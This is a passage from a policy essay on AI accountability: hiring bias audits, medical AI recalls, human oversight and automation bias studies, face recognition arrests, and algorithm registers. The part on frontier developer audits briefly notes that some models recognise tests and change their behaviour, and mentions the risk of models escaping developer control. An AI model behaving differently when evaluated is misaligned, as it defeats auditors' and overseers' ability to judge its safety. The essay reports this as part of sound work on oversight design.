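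The New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) summarises a bill that would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaints portal. Harmalkar presents the bill as a response to the Comptroller's audit in *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill*. But the office would handle complaints under consumer protection laws, so it is unclear whether the office would help people who were turned down for a job.

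### Repairing the audit

Nobody has shown that Local Law 144 reduces discrimination, and the published data are too poor to show that it doesn't. Even if enforcement led every employer to post an audit like the current ones, applicants would still not know how a particular employer's tool treats people like them.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place, and that employers keep old versions available. To deal with null compliance, the city could require employers that use unaudited hiring software to file a short statement of why they consider it exempt. The auditor should use the employer's own applicants and actual cut-off score when there is enough data, and show how much the missing data could change the result.

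A ratio below 0.8 should also have some consequence, such as requiring the employer to explain the gap or look for its cause. An automatic ban would be too crude because small groups often produce low ratios by chance. Finding the cause matters because US law forbids employers from adjusting test scores by race, so they have to change what the tool measures or find a better tool.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the different approaches other states have chosen. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic, whether or not they have done an audit. This targets the harm directly, but someone still has to detect the effect before they can sue.

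Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, does not require bias audits, but courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they decide a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, at least if they expect to be sued. However, judges may give employers credit for a poor test, as they did for equal-opportunity offices.

### Sensitive data and bias testing in the EU

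A European employer would find it even harder to calculate impact ratios by ethnicity, because it usually has no record of applicants' ethnicity and the GDPR treats ethnicity as sensitive data. Employers can already test for differences by sex and age because those are not sensitive data under the GDPR.

The 2024 AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias if nothing else would work, not even artificial or anonymised data. Providers had to protect the sensitive data, keep other organisations from seeing it, and delete it after correcting the bias.

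The European Commission proposed extending this permission to the providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. A good argument for including deployers is that a CV-screening tool may treat groups alike in the developer's tests but still disadvantage one group among a particular employer's applicants. Only the employer has the data to find out.

In January 2026 the EDPB, the board of national data protection regulators, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, recommended limiting the permission to situations where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. Without such a limit, a film recommendation service could collect data on its users' ethnicity or health to check for bias, and a leak could harm them more than a biased recommendation would.

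The final AI Omnibus kept a wider permission but limited it to strictly necessary uses. This removes a legal obstacle to testing, but employers may still lack the data they need. Employers in New York were already free to ask applicants about race, and many applicants did not answer. The 2024 rule against letting other organisations see the data is also hard to reconcile with independent auditing, since an outside auditor needs access.

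### Performance tests for medical AI

A tool can treat every group alike and still make poor predictions for all of them, so it also needs a performance test. Performance is easier to test in medicine than in hiring. A cancer-detection program marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a biopsy later shows whether it was right. Researchers can count the tumours it missed and the false alarms it raised, then repeat the test at a hospital with different scanners and patients. Employers can't fully test a hiring tool this way, because they don't see how the people they rejected would have done the job.

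Even so, many medical AI products reach American hospitals without a clinical study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of them because it judges them similar enough to a device already on the market, a route that often requires no new trial.

The *JAMA Health Forum* research letter *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined recalls of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

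These figures do not prove that clinical testing would have prevented the recalls. Many unrecalled devices also had no reported validation. The FDA tends to ask for more evidence when a device is new or risky, so the tested and untested devices already differed. A manufacturer may also have left a study out of the public summary.

Company size also complicates the comparison. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. These companies may have rushed products to market to please investors. But large companies may also be better at reporting faults, and they sell more units, which gives hospitals more chances to notice a fault.

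The share of early recalls partly reflects the rapid growth in the number of AI devices. Many of the 950 had not been on sale for long, so any recall they had was necessarily early. Some recalls also concern faults, such as a physical hazard, that a test of diagnostic accuracy would not reveal.

The case for clinical testing is still stronger than that for New York's bias audits in their current form. Tests of diagnostic accuracy check for the kind of fault that most often led to recalls. The FDA can refuse to authorise a device that fails, while an employer can keep using a hiring tool that does badly in an audit.

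The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to tell customers what that level is. For medical devices, this duty overlaps with European device law, which already requires manufacturers to evaluate clinical performance. No equivalent law covers hiring software, so the delay of its accuracy rules to December 2027 leaves a larger gap.

### Audits of frontier AI developers

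Independent audits are spreading to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Illinois law requires them, and six companies have promised them under the White House accord.

These auditors will have a harder job than those in New York. No simple ratio measures the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Some models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour. An auditor can more easily check whether a company followed its own safety plan, but a company with a weak plan could pass that audit every year.

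The auditor's independence matters too, and there is experimental evidence on how to protect it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to choose and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, auditors were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements.

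Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and factories reduced their pollution.

Only a few organisations can test a frontier model, so assigning auditors at random would be difficult. But AI companies could pay into a common fund instead of paying their auditors directly, and a government institute could repeat some of the tests. Auditors would also need access to the models a company uses internally before release, since some risks begin with internal use. They should be able to report a serious danger to the government without the company's permission.

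The rules should also state in advance what a developer must do after a bad result, such as delaying a release or restricting who can use the model. Otherwise the developer could pay for an excellent audit, publish it and release the model unchanged.

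## Human oversight and staff training

Tests and audits measure a system's overall performance, so a system can pass them and still be wrong about a particular applicant or patient. The AI Act relies on human oversight to catch those mistakes before they do harm. Reviewing a decision after someone complains is a separate safeguard.

### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

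The AI Omnibus kept the wording of both articles but postponed them, along with the other high-risk duties, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires the deployer to check whether its overseers catch errors. An employer could appoint an experienced recruiter and give her 300 automated rejections to approve in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves 90 seconds for each. The employer's paperwork would look compliant, though a strict regulator might judge the oversight ineffective.

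*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance. A person who sees only monthly totals can't correct a decision about an individual applicant.

### When a reviewer prevents harm

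A reviewer prevents harm only if she notices the error, can judge the case better than the system, has time to check and is allowed to overrule the system. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the legal adviser Sandra Palmen recognised that the tax authority had treated parents wrongly but lacked the power to correct the mistake. A recruiter who is allowed to overrule the software may still not know that it has misread a CV.

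Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those errors but also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions. She fixes 25 errors and adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 63. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how often people catch AI errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

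The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on such reviewers. In a 2022 review of government policies that require human oversight of algorithms, he argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the human who supposedly controls it.

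Green's own experiments were part of the evidence. In 2019 he and Yiling Chen asked people to assess defendants from pretrial case files, with and without an algorithm's risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't reliably tell how accurate it was. The participants were not judges, but judges can be poor overseers in a different way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of Kentucky judges, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

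### Can professionals stop a biased system?

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants were 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

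About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics the AI favoured.

The warning didn't help. Professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

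The professionals did often overrule the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they overruled it no more often when it discriminated. An employer's figures on how often its recruiters overrule the software are therefore very weak evidence of whether those recruiters are preventing discrimination.

In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Article 14 only requires that the overseer be able to overrule the system.

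The experiment was an online game with small payments, and participants saw only six characteristics of each applicant, fewer than recruiters normally know. The generic AI also predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%), so participants had a financial reason to follow it. But employers have a similar incentive when a biased tool seems to find productive staff. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar result from a University of Washington experiment, in which people who chose three of five candidates for interview tended to reproduce the racial bias in the AI's suggestions.

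### Doctors and wrong answers

Researchers can measure oversight more precisely in medicine, where they usually know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

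| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases in which the tool's suggestion was wrong. The results probably overstate the danger in ordinary hospitals, since few would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

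*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial of pathologists. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and a pathologist did worse by adopting its error in only 12 of those 120 (10%). Pathologists may have got some of the other 108 wrong for other reasons.

The difference may partly reflect who took part in the studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker, or absent, among experts doing tasks close to their real job. But the radiologists were also experts, so expertise alone does not always prevent the bias.

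#### When the machine usually knows better

A good AI system makes overseers more accurate on average, which can hide the errors they miss. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians, nearly all experienced in dermatology, to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

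In 48 cases a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been quicker to see support in a source. Citations are supposed to help people check the AI, but here they may have made its mistakes more convincing.

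The counts also imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. This is not unusual. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

As AI systems improve, overseers will less often know better than the system, so a general instruction to check its output will add less. Overseers can still contribute information the system lacks, such as a fact missing from the file. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's workshops saw this as their main value, though some of what they called judgement may have been prejudice. Requiring them to record which fact justified overruling the system would help to distinguish judgement from prejudice.

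### What makes people catch more errors

Showing overseers the AI's reasoning often fails to prevent over-reliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In an experiment described in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not undo the effect of biased advice on doctors. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A highlighted line in a contract is easy to check, unlike a list of weights in a credit model.

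Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer works better. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that wrong suggestions influenced physicians particularly when they appeared early. But the person then has to do the whole task, which removes much of the time saving from using AI. An organisation could use this method for a random sample of cases, or only for the most serious decisions.

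Correcting an error should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If a caseworker can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a page to reject it, the design discourages oversight.

Warnings about particular cases can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence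 interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which one worked. The signals may also fail when all the models make the same mistake, which is when a human check would be most valuable.

### Face recognition and arrests

Police face recognition is a useful real-world case because some forces have turned oversight into specific rules. The software compares a picture of a suspect, often a still from a security camera, with mugshots or driving licence photos and returns people who look similar. An innocent person can be the best match even if the software works as intended.

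Detroit adopted its first facial recognition policy in 2019, after using the technology for nearly two years without one. The policy required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it. A match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, these rules did not prevent the misidentification in February 2023 of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was not.

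The earlier arrest of Robert Williams over a watch theft shows how police can add evidence without independently checking the match. Detroit police put his photo in a lineup after a face recognition search had wrongly suggested him. Someone who had not been in the shop during the theft picked him from six photos by comparing them with the security video. Like the match, that choice rested on his resemblance to the man in the video, so it was not an independent check. Even a real eyewitness might pick an innocent lookalike, because the software has searched a huge database for people who resemble the culprit.

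Williams sued, and the 2024 settlement closed this loophole. According to the ACLU of Michigan, which represented him, police may not arrest someone based solely on a match, or on a lineup that directly follows one. They also may not hold a lineup without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. Officers must be trained on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) adds that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used the technology, and that a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

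#### What followed in Detroit

Detroit police ran nine face recognition searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, BridgeDetroit reports. The police department attributes the fall to the stricter rules, which took effect in August 2024. But it ran only 28 searches in all of 2024, compared with about 100 the year before. At the 2023 rate, it would have run nearly 60 by the end of July, so the decline must have started before the rules took effect. Lawsuits and bad publicity, or the expectation of new rules, may have made officers cautious.

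BridgeDetroit mentions no wrongful arrest in the city since the settlement. But with nine searches a year, only one of which produced a lead, the absence of wrongful arrests would be likely under almost any rule. The department has no figures on how many searches led to arrests or convictions, so nobody can say how many crimes went unsolved because of the settlement. The settlement also required an audit of past cases in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The department has completed the audit but did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

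#### Cases elsewhere

The ACLU knows of at least 14 people in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested after false facial recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, since defendants often don't know that police used the software. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports on Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

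Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His lawsuit alleges that the detective relied solely on a face recognition match, although department policy treated matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective the immunity that often protects police from such lawsuits. If other courts agree, officers will have a personal reason to look for independent evidence before arresting someone based on a match.

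The AI Act has similar rules for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face from a security video. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt the police if lawmakers consider this disproportionate. When police search recorded footage, they may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the match. As with Detroit's 2019 policy, police could satisfy this rule by adding a lineup that provides no independent evidence. National guidance could close that gap before the rules start to apply in December 2027.

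### The AI literacy duty

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers staff who work with any AI system, not only the people who oversee high-risk systems under Article 26. The European Commission wanted to free companies from this duty because it "does not achieve its objective" and causes serious compliance concerns. Companies said they didn't know what level of literacy was "sufficient" and feared that national authorities would have too much discretion. In the Commission's survey of AI Pact members, 54% said this uncertainty had cost them extra money even though they were already training their staff.

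These complaints show that the duty was unclear and annoying, but not that it was ineffective, because the Commission gave no figures on what staff had learned or whether they made fewer mistakes. The duty had applied for less than ten months, and many member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act. An early version of the recital, in a Council of the EU document, called the general duty "ineffective". The legislators dropped that word from the final law and wrote only that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation.

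The data protection authorities' *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) argues for keeping the original duty. It says that literacy helps staff think critically about AI and comply with the other rules, and that merely encouraging training would undermine its purpose. It suggests that the Commission publish guidance for companies that don't know what to do. Guidance is a good answer to the complaint about uncertainty, but the opinion presents no evidence that training works either.

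The final law is a compromise that keeps a weaker duty on companies and gives them more help to meet it. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

#### Does training help people catch errors?

The most relevant trial suggests that training is not enough to prevent people from relying on wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half received ChatGPT's normal recommendations for six cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected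 only those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower on average.

Training may have prevented some errors, but all the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions research suggesting that AI support helps doctors more when they also have AI-literacy training. But doctors can score better on average and still be poor at catching the AI's mistakes, as the dermatologists were.

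Twenty hours is also far more than most companies would offer. At the Commission's assumed cost of up to €1,000 per firm, a typical course might be an online video and a quiz. No trial described here shows that such a course helps staff notice a wrong answer, so the original duty may have been mostly paperwork for a firm that uses AI only to draft emails. From December 2027, Article 26 will require suitable training for staff who review loan refusals, which will make the general duty in Article 4 less important for them. Until then, Article 4 is the AI Act's only training requirement for those staff, and the Omnibus weakened it while postponing Article 26.

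### Writing a better oversight rule

The evidence favours rules that tell the overseer what to do in a specific situation. "Do not arrest without independent evidence" is easier for staff to follow and for a court to enforce than "remain aware of automation bias". Similarly, a lender could require a reviewer to check income against the original documents before refusing a loan. Detroit's figures don't prove that its rule prevented wrongful arrests, but the rule addresses a known cause of them.

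Other decisions need judgement, and the strongest case there is for using experienced reviewers who have the time and authority to overrule the system. Employers should also protect reviewers who overrule it, since few people will keep rejecting recommendations if their manager treats every rejection as a delay.

Little evidence supports simply putting a person between the system and the decision. This can even do harm if an organisation uses a system it would otherwise have considered too risky, then blames the reviewer for the system's mistakes. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine similarly urged EU legislators to use the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. They cited cases where people corrected bad algorithmic advice, and their own experiment, in which people failed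 to learn to disregard such advice even after several rounds.

Such a test need not be expensive. An employer could add 50 fictitious applications with known errors to its reviewers' normal work, and 50 that the system had assessed correctly. If the reviewers caught only five of the errors, or overturned 20 of the correct assessments, the employer would know that its safeguard wasn't working. The European standards bodies have not finished the technical standards for high-risk systems, and could include such a test without a change to the law.

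## Registers, records and technical documentation

Outsiders can usually find out whether a company tested its software, or tested the people overseeing it, only if the company kept a record. AI and data laws require several kinds of record. Citizens, journalists and researchers can use public registers to see which AI systems exist and who is responsible for them. Internal records under Article 30 of the GDPR describe what an organisation does with personal data, mainly so that the data protection regulator can ask to see them. Technical documentation explains to regulators and prospective customers how a system works and how well.

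Registers, records and technical documentation are all enabling requirements. A record is worth keeping if someone uses it and could not get the same information more easily by asking for it when needed.

### Why the AI Act registers exempted systems

From December 2027, providers must enter most Annex III high-risk systems in an EU database, along with systems they have judged exempt. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists the four grounds for an exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from someone's usual pattern of decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a standard layout probably qualifies. But a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so a tool that ranks applicants by likely performance can't be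 exempted.

A high-risk system leaves evidence of its status besides its register entry. Its provider must sign a declaration of conformity, supply instructions for use and sometimes obtain a certificate from an outside body. An exempted system needs none of these, and its provider writes an assessment and keeps it on file. A national authority can demand the assessment, but it first has to learn that the system exists and that the provider considers it exempt. The register entry may be the only evidence of this outside the company.

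When the European Commission proposed to drop this registration, the EDPB and EDPS warned that providers would have an incentive to claim exemptions they weren't entitled to. That incentive is strong because an exempted provider avoids the full cost of the high-risk duties. By contrast, the Commission estimates that registration would cost all exempted providers together only about €148,500 a year.

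Honest mistakes are likely too. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tools that help companies work out which of the Act's duties apply to them. The tools' reports often gave a plausible risk level without making clear which facts supported it. One of the tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

The table compares the information providers must enter for each kind of system, based on the current list in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

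| Information in the register | High-risk system | Self-exempted system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name, purpose and market status | Yes | Yes |
| Short description of the data used and how the system works | Yes | No |
| Declaration of conformity | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes, except in policing and migration | No |
| Countries where the system is available | Yes | Dropped in 2026 |
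| Exemption ground claimed | Not applicable | Yes |
| Reasons for the exemption | Not applicable | Dropped in 2026 |

An official can spot a wrongly claimed exemption even from a short entry. If a provider gives the purpose as "ranks job applicants" and claims the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, the official should ask for the full assessment, because ranking people usually involves profiling them. A provider that describes the purpose vaguely will be harder to catch now that it no longer has to publish its reasons for claiming the exemption.

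Buyers could also use the register. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the data protection authorities feared that ending registration would make it harder for deployers to check what they were buying. An employer could, for example, compare the purpose listed in the register with what the salesperson promised.

The register is less helpful to a rejected job applicant. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, private employers don't have to register the systems they use, so the applicant must already know the software's name to look it up. The public also can't see entries for high-risk systems in some security-related areas, and those in critical infrastructure go into national databases instead.

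Registration easily meets the second half of the test, because an authority can't request an assessment of a system it doesn't know exists. It is harder to tell whether anyone will use the entries. There is no experience with the EU database yet, but governments have run registers of their own algorithms for several years.

### Registers of government algorithms

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city algorithm registers in September 2020, and by 2024 there were 69 active registers worldwide. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews the research on European registers and examines two German platforms in detail.

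The German federal administration's register, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use. By May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and another 205 in planning or retirement. Agencies take part voluntarily, so the number of missing systems can't be determined from the register. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system that Peljto and colleagues analysed, and the register contained no public explanation. It lists each system's risk class but not how the agency determined it.

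Peljto and colleagues conclude that the register mainly helps agencies learn from each other and reuse software. That may save public money, but the register gives citizens little to check. The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, lists 1,305 AI projects and publishes nothing about their risks. It exists to promote research and innovation, so judging it as a safeguard would be unfair.

The Netherlands has had a national register since December 2022. A 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, summarised by Peljto and colleagues, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and oversight bodies and campaign groups said the information was of limited use to them. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that only about 5% of the AI systems government organisations reported to it in 2024 were in the register,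 though registration was not yet legally required.

The systems that agencies leave out of a register matter as much as the number they enter. According to research by Cath and Jansen, cited by Peljto and colleagues, Amsterdam and Helsinki at first listed mostly uncontroversial uses and excluded welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. A register with those exclusions would not have revealed the model that the Dutch tax authority used to select parents for fraud checks.

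#### Do mandatory registers do better?

The UK introduced a standard for describing public-sector algorithms in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the government had published only 33 records by that January. The number was implausibly low for a government of that size, but departments had little reason to hurry because the duty carried no penalty or deadline.

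American federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. When the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, checked the lists in 2023, twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information on each one. By the end of 2024 the combined inventory had grown to more than 1,700 uses. Some of that growth must reflect wider use of AI, so the increase doesn't show how much the reporting improved.

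New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools. The state Comptroller, whose staff reviewed the city's enforcement of its hiring law, has also audited how the city governs its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations by April 2026. The city still had no complete inventory of AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary.

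The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. A longer list is progress, but it can still omit the tools that matter most. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which was due by June 2026, is supposed to evaluate the tools and handle complaints. Route Fifty found that the city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else.

An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the register with contracts, budgets and software licences. Without such a check, registering a controversial system invites questions that an agency could probably avoid by leaving it out. New York's hiring audits had the same problem, because employers that published nothing escaped review.

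#### Who has used them

Journalists have got useful information from the American inventories. In January 2026 *Wired* used Homeland Security's list to identify the Japanese company NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration agents use on people they stop. The agency had not named the supplier before. Reporters can also file records requests, but these can take months and reporters have to know what to ask for.

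Such cases seem to be uncommon, and it is hard to find a court ruling that depended on a register entry. The best-documented benefit is inside the agencies. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in the Dutch register made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks. She called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The finding is based on officials' own reports, so it doesn't establish that they changed any systems. An impact assessment should also already make them ask these questions.

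The evidence therefore supports shorter, complete registers over detailed ones that agencies fill in when they like. An entry with a name, a purpose and a contact lets an outsider ask for the rest. Governments should also decide who will read the entries. Peljto and colleagues cite research arguing that registers create accountability only if an audience can interpret the information and act on it, which ordinary citizens rarely have time to do.

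### Internal records under the GDPR

Article 30 requires an organisation to record why it uses personal data, whose data it uses, who receives the data, whether they leave the EU, and, where possible, when it will delete them and how it protects them. A shop might have one entry for its payroll, one for its loyalty cards and one for its security cameras. The regulator can demand to see the record, but the public has no right to see it.

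The record-keeping exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 employees doesn't cover data use that is more than occasional, involves sensitive data or could put people at risk. Small employers run payroll every month, so nearly all of them still have to keep at least a short record.

In May 2025 the European Commission proposed making the GDPR's record-keeping exemption usable in practice and extending it to organisations with fewer than 750 employees. These organisations would need to keep records only of data use likely to put people at high risk. The proposal is part of a package for smaller companies, separate from the Data Omnibus, and has not yet changed the GDPR.

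In 2018 the Dutch regulator requested records of data processing from 30 large companies as an early check on GDPR compliance, and the Irish regulator later reviewed the records of 30 organisations and published guidance on improving them. These records can show investigators which departments hold the data and which outside companies received it, so they know whom to question. But there seem to be no figures on how often this changes the outcome of an investigation. Fines are usually for what an organisation did with the data, and a missing record tends to be one charge among several.

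Small firms with low-risk data would probably spend less time on records if they produced them only when the regulator asked. Suppose 1,000 such firms each spend five hours a year updating their records, or 5,000 hours in total, and the regulator investigates two of them. If those two firms could each reconstruct their records in 100 hours, producing them on request would take only 200 hours. With these invented numbers, routine record-keeping would save time only if the regulator investigated more than 50 of the 1,000 firms each year.

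There are two objections to this calculation. A company that writes its record after a complaint may leave out whatever caused the complaint, which makes that record less reliable. Companies also need to know where they keep personal data to answer people who ask to see or delete it. Many would therefore keep some kind of list even without Article 30, which reduces both the savings from the exemption and the harm it could do.

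The exemption looks like a reasonable simplification for a builder or a restaurant chain. It is riskier for a small technology company, because a firm with 40 employees can hold data on millions of people. Such a firm would often still need to keep a record because its data use is high-risk, but it would judge the risk itself. Dutch public agencies already struggle with similar judgements about impact assessments, even though they have privacy officers to advise them.

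### Model cards in American hospitals

No authority has yet used the technical documentation that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. American health software is a better test, because a similar rule has applied to it for almost two years and the government has decided to abolish the rule.

A model card is a standard summary of what an AI model is for, what data it learned from and how well it works. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. In 2023 it adopted a rule requiring model-card information for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. The rule had a wide reach because certified software supports care in more than 96% of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. But it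 covered only tools that developers supplied as part of their certified software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026).

From January 2025, developers had to let users see 31 items of information about each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, says these items included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer had validated it and would monitor it. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks.

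#### The case for removing them

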